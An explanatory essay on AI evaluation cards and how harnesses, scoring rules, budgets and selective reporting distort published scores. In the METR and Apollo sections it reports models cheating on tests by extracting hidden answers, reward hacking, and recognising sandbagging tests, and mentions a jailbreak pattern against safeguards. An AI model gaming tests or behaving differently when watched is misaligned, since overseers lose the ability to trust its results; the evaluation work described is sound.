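# Published evaluation cards for AI models: what they should disclose and who should verify them

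## What is an evaluation card, and who is meant to answer for what?

An evaluation card is a structured public document that reports how an artificial intelligence (AI) model was tested, who tested it, what the results were and the limits of what they show. AI companies publish this material when they release a model, usually as part of a longer document. Independent testing organisations and government institutes also publish it. Buyers, researchers and officials rely on it because few of them can repeat the tests themselves. "Evaluation card" is a loose term for all such documents, and several research groups have recently given very similar names to documents with quite different purposes.

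A typical claim in such a document is "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". GPT-5 is a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and MATH is a large set of competition mathematics problems. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses this claim as an example and traces it to its source. The claim names the wrong test, because the score is for the advanced mathematics portion of MATH-500, a smaller set drawn from MATH. The score comes from the results of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and it measures accuracy, the share of answers that were right.

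Anyone who wanted to rely on the 0.994 would still need to know how many attempts the model got at each problem, whether it could run code, whether the problems were in its training data, and whether whoever ran the test stood to gain from a high score.

An evaluation is any test or measurement of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A benchmark is an evaluation with a defined dataset and scoring method, so that people can put many models through the same test. A harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control logic that testers put around a model to get it through a task. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the model's strongest performance, or whatever behaviour they are looking for. It matters most when failure is the reassuring result,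 because a model's failure at a dangerous task after ten minutes of half-hearted prompting is very little evidence that it can't do the task.

An evaluation is first-party when the model's developer conducts it and third-party when an outside organisation does. Reuel and colleagues also record a "collaborative" category for results that the developer and an outside organisation produce together.

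### From datasheets to cards about the test

The idea for these documents comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data that developers use to train and test models. The creators of a dataset would answer a list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what others should use it for. They would do this by hand, partly so that they would think about their choices while they could still change them. The paper also says that a datasheet does not serve as verification or proof of what is in the dataset.

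*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to models. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on some groups of people than on others, but only after companies had put the systems into use. The paper proposed publishing each model with a one- or two-page card that states the model's intended uses and reports its performance by group. One example card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

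A product often contains several models along with other software, so *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed system cards, which describe a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented them as a way to help everyday users who struggle to see how and why AI shapes what a product shows them. AI companies now also use "system card" for the document they publish with a new model, which covers the model, its safeguards and its product setting, and includes evaluations.

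In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) grouped datasheets, model cards and system cards together and was critical of them. Developers often cited Mitchell and colleagues as their guide, but their documents differed so much in breadth and depth that readers struggled to compare them. Readers also had trouble telling whether a developer was obscuring information or nobody knew it.

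A model card contains scores, but *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) argues that the format offers no structured way to record how they were obtained. Between April 2025 and June 2026, four groups proposed documents about the evaluation itself.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances of a test, such as who the auditors were, who paid them and what access they had. It uses "audit" for the formal process and "evaluation" for the benchmark or other procedure within it. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a model card or system card. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short summary of all the evaluations of one model. Bordes and colleagues at Meta wrote a 27-item questionnaire for describing an evaluation method. The EvalEval Coalition,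 which includes Reuel and colleagues, built a public platform called EvalEval Evaluation Cards. It links about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models to information on the benchmarks and the conditions of each run.

Software fills in most of that platform from public material, which is the opposite of what Gebru and colleagues wanted. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because evaluators have not widely adopted forms that they must complete by hand. But software can only collect what someone has published, so it will miss a pilot test that a developer ran and never disclosed. Still, a thoughtful form records nothing if nobody fills it in, and the EvalEval group probably has the better argument on adoption.

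| Document | Who writes it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet (2018) | The dataset's creators | Origin, contents and uses of a dataset | The models that people test on the data, and their results |
| Model card (2018) | The model's developer | Intended uses, performance, known limits | A structured record of how each score came about |
| System card (2022) | The developer of the system or product | The whole system; in current use, also safeguards and tests | A common format for the tests |
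| Audit card (2025) | The auditor, inside or outside the developer | The circumstances of an evaluation | Full technical detail for each type of test |
| EvalCards (2025) | The model's developer | A summary of one model's evaluations | The full method and limits of each benchmark |
| Eval Factsheets (2025) | Whoever creates the evaluation | The design of one evaluation | Any particular model's results |
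| EvalEval Evaluation Cards (2026) | Mostly software, from public sources | Results across many models, linked to benchmark and run details | Whatever nobody has published |

The names EvalCards, Eval Factsheets and EvalEval Evaluation Cards are easy to confuse, and shared authorship adds to the confusion. Dhar is also an author of the EvalEval paper, and Reuel of the audit cards paper. The MATH score shows how the three formats differ. In the EvalCards format, GPT-5 would have one card, with MATH as a row among other benchmarks. An Eval Factsheet for MATH would describe where the problems came from and how scoring works, without mentioning GPT-5. On the EvalEval platform, a reader could trace the 0.994 to the subset, the scoring rule and the party that reported it.

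### What accountability requires

People often ask for evaluation cards in the name of accountability, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". Bovens wanted to determine whether European Union bodies were accountable, so he needed a definition narrow enough to test them against. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

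Much of what is called accountability fails this test. If a public body opens its files to everyone but no particular forum examines them, Bovens counts that only as transparency. He also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Those consequences can be fines or court orders, but having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be enough.

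Bovens had public institutions in mind, but his definition also applies reasonably well to AI companies, because it does not require the forum to have appointed the actor or given it its powers. The same is true of courts, which judge many people they did not appoint.

Suppose a developer releases a model along with a card reporting that the model did badly on a test of skill at cyberattacks. Although the score is the model's, the developer is the actor and has to justify its own conduct in choosing the test, deciding how hard to try to elicit the skill, selecting the results to report and releasing the model. Many employees, and perhaps an outside laboratory, will have had a part in this. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and one of his remedies is to treat the organisation as a single actor, so that outsiders do not have to find out which employee dropped an inconvenient result.

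The forum is harder to identify, because a card on a website is addressed to everybody, whereas an account in Bovens's sense goes to someone in particular. He distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. For an AI developer, these might be a parliamentary committee, a court, a regulator, fellow researchers, and customers or campaign groups. They would want different things from a card. A court would look for a breach of some legal standard, while a researcher would want enough detail to reproduce the score. A public card most easily reaches the social forums, but Bovens is doubtful about these because they often have no means of passing judgement or imposing a sanction.

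The forum must also be able to ask questions, such as how long the testers spent trying to make the model succeed and whether it succeeded in any run the company left out. Anyone can post such questions online, but they become part of accountability only if someone at the company has to reply. Dhar and colleagues therefore want each report to come with a submission form, a named team responsible for answering, published deadlines, and corrections when a complaint proves right. They examined the public documentation of three models, OLMo 2, Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, and found no structured procedure for disputing an evaluation claim in any of them. For Gemini, the nearest thing was a pointer to a developer forum. Three cases are too few to establish how common such procedures are, but they show that a developer can publish many scores without offering any way to contest them.

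The company's reply is only a courtesy unless a poor answer can have consequences. For example, a regulator with the power to do so could order a new test or impose a fine, customers could switch to a competitor, or the company might have to withdraw the claim publicly.

An evaluation card supplies the information that accountability starts with and, if its writers explain their choices, some of the justification. It cannot supply anyone to question the developer, judge the answers or impose a penalty. Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced model cards, wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they named third-party auditing among the tools that should accompany them.

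An evaluation card has some value on its own. Writing it may improve the work, as Gebru and colleagues hoped writing datasheets would. Bovens also observes that actors who expect a bad verdict often change their conduct beforehand, so accountability can take effect before anyone asks a question. But this requires a forum whose verdict the actor has reason to fear. A company that expects no questions benefits only from reflecting on its work as it writes the card, and only if it was already inclined to reflect.

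### Disclosure, verification and enforcement

Disclosure, verification and enforcement are separate tasks, and arguments about evaluation cards go wrong when people treat them as one. Disclosure means the developer or tester states what it did and what it found. Verification means someone other than the author checks whether those statements are true. Enforcement means someone with power over the author penalizes the author for false or missing statements.

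For the score on MATH, disclosure would include the subset, the prompts and the number of attempts. An outside laboratory could verify the score by running the same problems under the same conditions or by checking the original logs. Enforcement might be a contract that entitles a customer to a refund if the score was false.

Bovens treats verification as part of the questioning stage, where the forum may challenge the adequacy of what the actor has told it. Other scholars give it more prominence. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists establishing facts as the first part of accountability, before applying standards and being able to sanction. Verification is worth treating as a separate stage for AI, because establishing the facts can require access to the model, computing power and specialist skill, which a parliamentary committee or a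 court is unlikely to have in house.

Disclosure, verification and enforcement can each exist without the others. A developer can fill in every field of a card with falsehoods. An outside laboratory can confirm a score that no one had a duty to publish, and a law can punish a company for failing to publish a card even if no official checks what published cards contain. The body that verifies also doesn't have to be the one that enforces. Bovens gives the example of public audit offices, which can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot compel anyone to make them, whereas parliament can do so by putting pressure on the minister.

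## Why is a published score not enough?

A developer can publish an accurate score and still badly mislead readers about the model. Testers choose the harness, the spending limit, the rule for what counts as success and which results to publish. Each choice can change the score, in one recent case by a factor of more than twenty. In most of the cases below, we can tell how much the choice mattered only because the testers disclosed it.

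### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published two scores on the day the model launched in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, but that explains very little of the gap. At the same maximum setting,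 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With the reasoning setting at "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

Neither number is wrong. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, while the Provider Adapter better indicates what a customer using OpenAI's features might get. A score becomes misleading when someone repeats it without naming the harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement but not a thirteenfold one. TNW admitted that it had published the mismatched comparison itself.

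The mismatch was unfair to Sol, which also does much better with this kind of help. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations. Even an endorsement from the benchmark's own staff can leave out the harness. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. ARC Prize obtained that figure in the Provider Adapter, which the quotation does not mention.

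### The scoring rule

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a measure called the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. So a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

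This method needs a rule for runs in which the model gets the right result by the wrong means. Testers often call this reward hacking. METR calls it cheating, and defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness, and showed how much the result depended on how it treated those runs (METR, 2026).

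| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it treated none of the three estimates as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

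It isn't obvious which rule is right. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures assumes it could not have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. From the same runs, a company could publish 270 hours to impress customers or 11.3 hours to reassure a regulator, without stating anything false in either case.

Sol is an extreme case, but an earlier model showed a smaller version of the problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After human reviewers found reward hacking among the successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

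### The budget

Language models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack. According to OpenAI's playbook, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit tested.

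AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks that take a person longer also take an AI agent more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have accurately reported that no model completed it.

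AISI also estimated time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For the leading models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in progress for models released over the past year also looked about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

Readers can't apply a standard correction for token budget to other people's scores, because extra tokens don't improve scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

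A low limit can also be justified. AISI kept a 2.5 million cap for one set of cyber measurements because, without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI disclosed the cap and warned that it understated what the models could do. A developer that wanted a dangerous skill to look modest could use the same cap without disclosing it.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Most people want to know how it would do on other questions of the same kind, and a sample of 100 can only answer that roughly. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, uses this example and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, reproduces it:

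centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers (0.83), n is the number of questions (100) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The centre is 0.8178 and the half-width is 0.0733, so the interval runs from about 74% to 89%. If testers drew many random sets of 100 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score.

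A second model that gets 87 out of 100 has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the two intervals overlap heavily. The overlap does not prove that the gap is noise, but two models with the same true score of 85%, each tested on a separate set of 100 questions, would finish four or more points apart nearly half the time.

Having both models answer the same questions helps, but not enough in this case. The strongest evidence for the second model would be that it got all of the first model's 83 right and four more. But if the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and all four would favor the same model one time in eight. With separate question sets, the difference between the same two percentages would pass the usual 95% threshold only at around 600 questions per model.

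A reader can do these sums only if the card gives the number of questions. According to TNW, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that Astra's system card did not give the number of items in an internal OpenAI test of hallucination. TNW also reports, citing *Fortune*, that OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% after launch and later changed it back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. That may well be true, but outsiders need the number of items to judge whether noise could explain a particular change.

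### Publishing only the best result

Sampling error becomes more misleading when a developer can choose among several results. Suppose ten variants of a model each have a true score of 80%, and each takes its own random test of 100 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will be about 80 + 1.54 × 4, or 86%.

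The developer can now announce a score of 86%, but the extra six points are luck. If the winning variant were tested on another 100 questions, it would score 80% on average. The gain would be smaller if all the variants answered the same questions, because a hard set would lower all their scores.

Publishing a confidence interval does not solve this. For a score of 86 out of 100, the interval is about 78% to 91%, which includes the true score of 80%. But the highest-scoring variant in ten such tests will have an interval entirely above 80% about 23% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a variant tested alone. Readers therefore need to know how many variants the developer tried.

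*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies had been gaining this kind of advantage on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The researchers found that some developers could test many variants privately without having to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models.

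"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of how much luck affects a model's score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Two identical copies of a small model, entered without telling the organisers, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors had a stake in the matter because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

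The paper also estimated the advantage by simulation, but its numbers are inconsistent. A summary of the findings says that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 raises it by about 50.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

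LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between identical copies is within the expected noise, but a developer who picks the best of many results exploits that noise. The intervals in the experiment extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of just under 11. By the same reasoning as before, the best of ten identical copies would gain roughly 16 points and the best of 27 roughly 21. More votes would reduce these gains, which is probably why LMArena's figure is lower. Luck alone therefore seems to give a modest advantage, far less than 100 points but enough to move a model up several places.

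Real variants also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That's reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the other variants' scores should stay private. In an earlier reply, LMArena had stressed that it published a score only for the version a company released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that a company could still try dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest.

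Private testing may also benefit developers by letting them collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. The experiment still shows how much training on similar material can raise a test score, so a reader would want to know whether a developer had done this.

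The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private testing, perhaps to three variants at a time. LMArena promised only that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Waiting for new votes would remove much of the luck from the score, since they work like a fresh set of questions, but it would not reveal how the other variants did.

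### A parallel from medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem. A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else, so researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results have many chances to find a success. Trial registration prevents this by requiring them to state their main outcome publicly in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered in advance.

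Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if those researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, the reported success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

The study still shows only an association, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. Because the registered trials are exactly the later ones, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had compared drugs with tougher alternatives, but the share using a placebo was nearly the same, 60% before and 64% after. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials.

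Registration binds medical researchers before they know the result, but a developer normally writes an evaluation card afterwards. A card that describes only the published test would not stop the developer from choosing which of ten variants to publish. To get the benefit that registration may have brought to medicine, developers would have to declare their tests in advance or disclose every variant and run.

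### The case for a standard form, and the objections

Much of the detail in these examples is available because ARC Prize, METR and AISI chose to publish it. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standards govern what their reports include. When authors decide what to disclose, they can leave out the choice that raised the score most, and readers may not notice. A standard form makes such omissions visible. For example, if every card has a line for the token budget, readers can see when it is blank and ask about it.

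A standard form should set a common list of facts to report without requiring everyone to run the same test. OpenAI now recommends that outside testers disclose the harness, the budget and their checks for reward hacking, among other things. AISI's low cap and ARC Prize's two harnesses were sensible choices for their purposes, and a rule allowing only one setup would have lost useful information. ISED also warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

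One objection is cost. Writing down the harness, the token limit, the scoring rule and the number of questions takes almost no effort, because the testers must already know them. Finding out how much those choices mattered can be expensive and slow. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings in both harnesses, and the costs in its table add up to about $360,000. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, partly because people have to review suspicious runs. AISI acknowledges that the most informative tests may be expensive and is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. Cost is a good reason not to demand full comparisons from every small laboratory, but it doesn't justify leaving out the settings of a test they have already run.

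Published details can help everyone even if few people read them, because those few can correct errors for the rest. In the Astra case, ARC Prize published both scores with a full table on launch day, and the mismatched comparison spread anyway, which gives some support to the objection that nobody will read the paperwork. But TNW used the same table to correct its mistake, and other journalists used it to report the two harnesses side by side the next day. The episode also suggests that the harness should appear right beside the score, so that people are less likely to leave it out when they copy the number.

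The most serious objection is that a card can give false comfort. A card for the best of the ten variants could correctly report the score of 86 out of 100, the confidence interval, the harness and the token budget. A reader would probably trust it more than a bare score, even though six of the points are luck. Adding a line for the number of variants tested would fix this particular problem, so the objection is partly an argument for a better form. But a developer could write "one" when the true answer was ten, and the card would look just as complete.

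## What should a card say about the test?

Suppose a developer releases a model called Larch 3 with this statement: "On our internal network-intrusion test, Larch 3 solved 18% of tasks, below our level of concern." Real results often come with as little detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) reports that AI companies' reports on their models frequently omit basic facts about method, and proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Governments, other researchers and OpenAI have published their own lists of what to report. Together, these lists contain about a dozen things that a reader should know before relying on the 18%.

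### The claim, the construct and the tasks

A card should begin with the claim that the testers want to support. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different setup. To show what a model can do, testers should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user might reasonably use. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To show that safeguards work, they should attack them as hard as the relevant adversary would. Larch 3's 18% might be a fair comparison with another model but a poor guide to the most it can do. Readers who don't know which claim the developer was testing can easily confuse the two.

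If the claim concerns danger, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to describe who might misuse the model, how they would do it, and which capabilities would help them. The developer should also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. In their sample text, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence against expert-level skill, because novices score 60% and the test is probably easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and means more testing is needed. Readers couldn't tell from the score alone that a low result on this test is more informative than a high one.

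The card should next define the construct, which is the ability or concept that the test should measure. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining the construct precisely and noting what the definition leaves out. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. A reader who knows only the name of Larch 3's test can't tell whether "network intrusion" means finding a flaw in one program or taking over a company's whole network. The network also warns that automated scoring can push testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know.

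A card should give the number and format of the tasks, and at least one example with an answer. If testers used only part of a longer test, it should say how many tasks the full test has and how they chose the subset, because a selection of unusually hard tasks would make a model look weak. It should also describe any changes to a well-known test. For its o3 model, OpenAI reported results on ProtocolQA, a published benchmark of laboratory questions, after changing the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make them harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but anyone who compared o3's score with earlier ProtocolQA scores would have been comparing results from two different tests.

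### The system, the harness and the effort

The card should identify the exact model version, its settings and the company running it. According to the International Network, different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it. Without this information, a customer may assume the score applies to the version on sale.

The card should also state whether the safeguards were on. If Larch 3 refused a quarter of the tasks, the 18% partly reflects those refusals. An attacker who used a jailbreak to get round the safeguards would then have a more capable model than the card suggests. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting how many attempts were affected by refusals.

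A card should describe the harness and tools so that readers don't credit the model alone with a result that depended on the software around it, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI suggests that testers could compare coding agents by running them all in Codex CLI, its own open-source harness. Anyone can inspect it, but a harness from one of the competitors may not be neutral, given how much OpenAI's own features helped Astra.

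The harness matters in tests of safeguards too. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that drew harmful cyber content from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex to build a harness that carried the pattern across conversation turns. OpenAI argues that testing only simple prompts would have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompts.

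The budget covers tokens, time, money and the number of attempts. "Pass@5" is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. If every task were equally hard and Larch 3 had an 18% chance on each attempt, its pass@5 would be 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but a reader who confused pass@5 with the single-attempt rate could still be badly wrong. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds only once in 20 attempts could still be useful to an attacker. At $5 an attempt, each success would cost about $100, provided the attacker could tell which attempt had worked. If the score was still rising at the largest budget tested, the card should call that score a lower bound.

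A card should record what the testers tried during elicitation, how long they spent and which tasks they practised on. The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five for first experiments, about 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the absolute size of each set matters more. The Network calls tuning on the final tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Readers need the record to rule out this mistake, which can make a model look better than it is, and to rule out too little tuning, which can make a capable model look weak.

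### From answers to a score

Some tasks have a single right answer that a program can check. For others, testers often use a second language model as a judge. The card should then name the judge, include its instructions, and report how often it agreed with people on a sample of answers. Otherwise a reader may attribute high scores to the model's skill when they come from a lenient judge. ISED gives the example of a judge that counts refusals and systematically misclassifies some answers, which would skew the result no matter how many questions the testers used. McCaslin and colleagues ask for similar details about human graders, including how often they agreed with one another.

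Comparing a model's score with a human baseline is useful only if readers know who the humans were. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers claim scores "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. A card should describe how the testers recruited and motivated participants, and how the participants' test differed from the model's. If a baseline isn't feasible, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

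To show how uncertain a result is, the card should give the number of tasks and runs and a confidence interval, which ISED wants for almost all evaluations, and explain what the interval covers. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports that NIST AI 800-3, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Running Larch 3 a hundred times on the same tasks would measure its accuracy on those tasks very precisely, but its accuracy on similar tasks would remain almost as uncertain as before, because the tasks tested might be unrepresentative. NIST tried a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression, on data from 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it could estimate the uncertainty more precisely than with current techniques.

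### How a validity check can change a result

Testers use validity checks to find reasons a score might be misleading. OpenAI lists reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A card should report how testers looked for each, what they found and how it affected the score.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo set up the tests so that the model understood that high scores might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one question-answering test and 99.6% on another task. From the scores alone, a reader would conclude that the model doesn't hide its abilities.

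Apollo also read the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In 52% of the samples from the sandbagging condition, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found none in the comparison samples, which suggests that something in the sandbagging scenario itself revealed the test. So GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it realised that someone was checking its honesty, and it might behave differently if it believed the threat was real.

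The score is still useful evidence despite this finding. Nearly half the samples showed no such signs, and almost all the answers in those samples must have been right, because almost every answer in the whole test was. That would be strong evidence if a model always mentioned its suspicions, but the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in Apollo's test, but that is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere than a score of 100% suggests.

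### Limits and expiry

A statement of limits should describe the situations the result doesn't cover. Dhar and colleagues want cards to list the languages that developers tested, because a claim that a model supports many languages doesn't show that it was tested in all of them. ISED distinguishes a user who asks a question once from an attacker who asks it in hundreds of ways. A model that passes a test designed for the first might fail one designed for the second.

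The lists include less about when a result stops applying. Reuel and colleagues include a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has been replaced, and McCaslin and colleagues ask for predictions about performance in the near future. A developer could also name the changes that would require a new test, such as an updated model, weaker safeguards or new tools, so that people don't keep quoting the score after the product has changed.

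Tasks can also go out of date. ISED's example is a question about who is currently prime minister of Canada. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup, so readers didn't have to compare old scores with new ones.

### Fixing the plan beforehand

Preregistration means committing to a plan before collecting the data, as the later heart trials did with their main outcomes. The International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations and describes a demanding version, in which testers document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. For Larch 3, a plan could specify the tasks, harness, budget, scoring rule and number of variants, how to treat refusals and cheating, and what score would cause concern.

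If the developer saw the 18% and then set its level of concern at 20%, its statement that Larch 3 fell below the level is worthless. McCaslin and colleagues therefore require developers to disclose whether they set such thresholds before or after the run. They also ask what result would have disproved the developer's conclusions and whether the developer registered this in advance.

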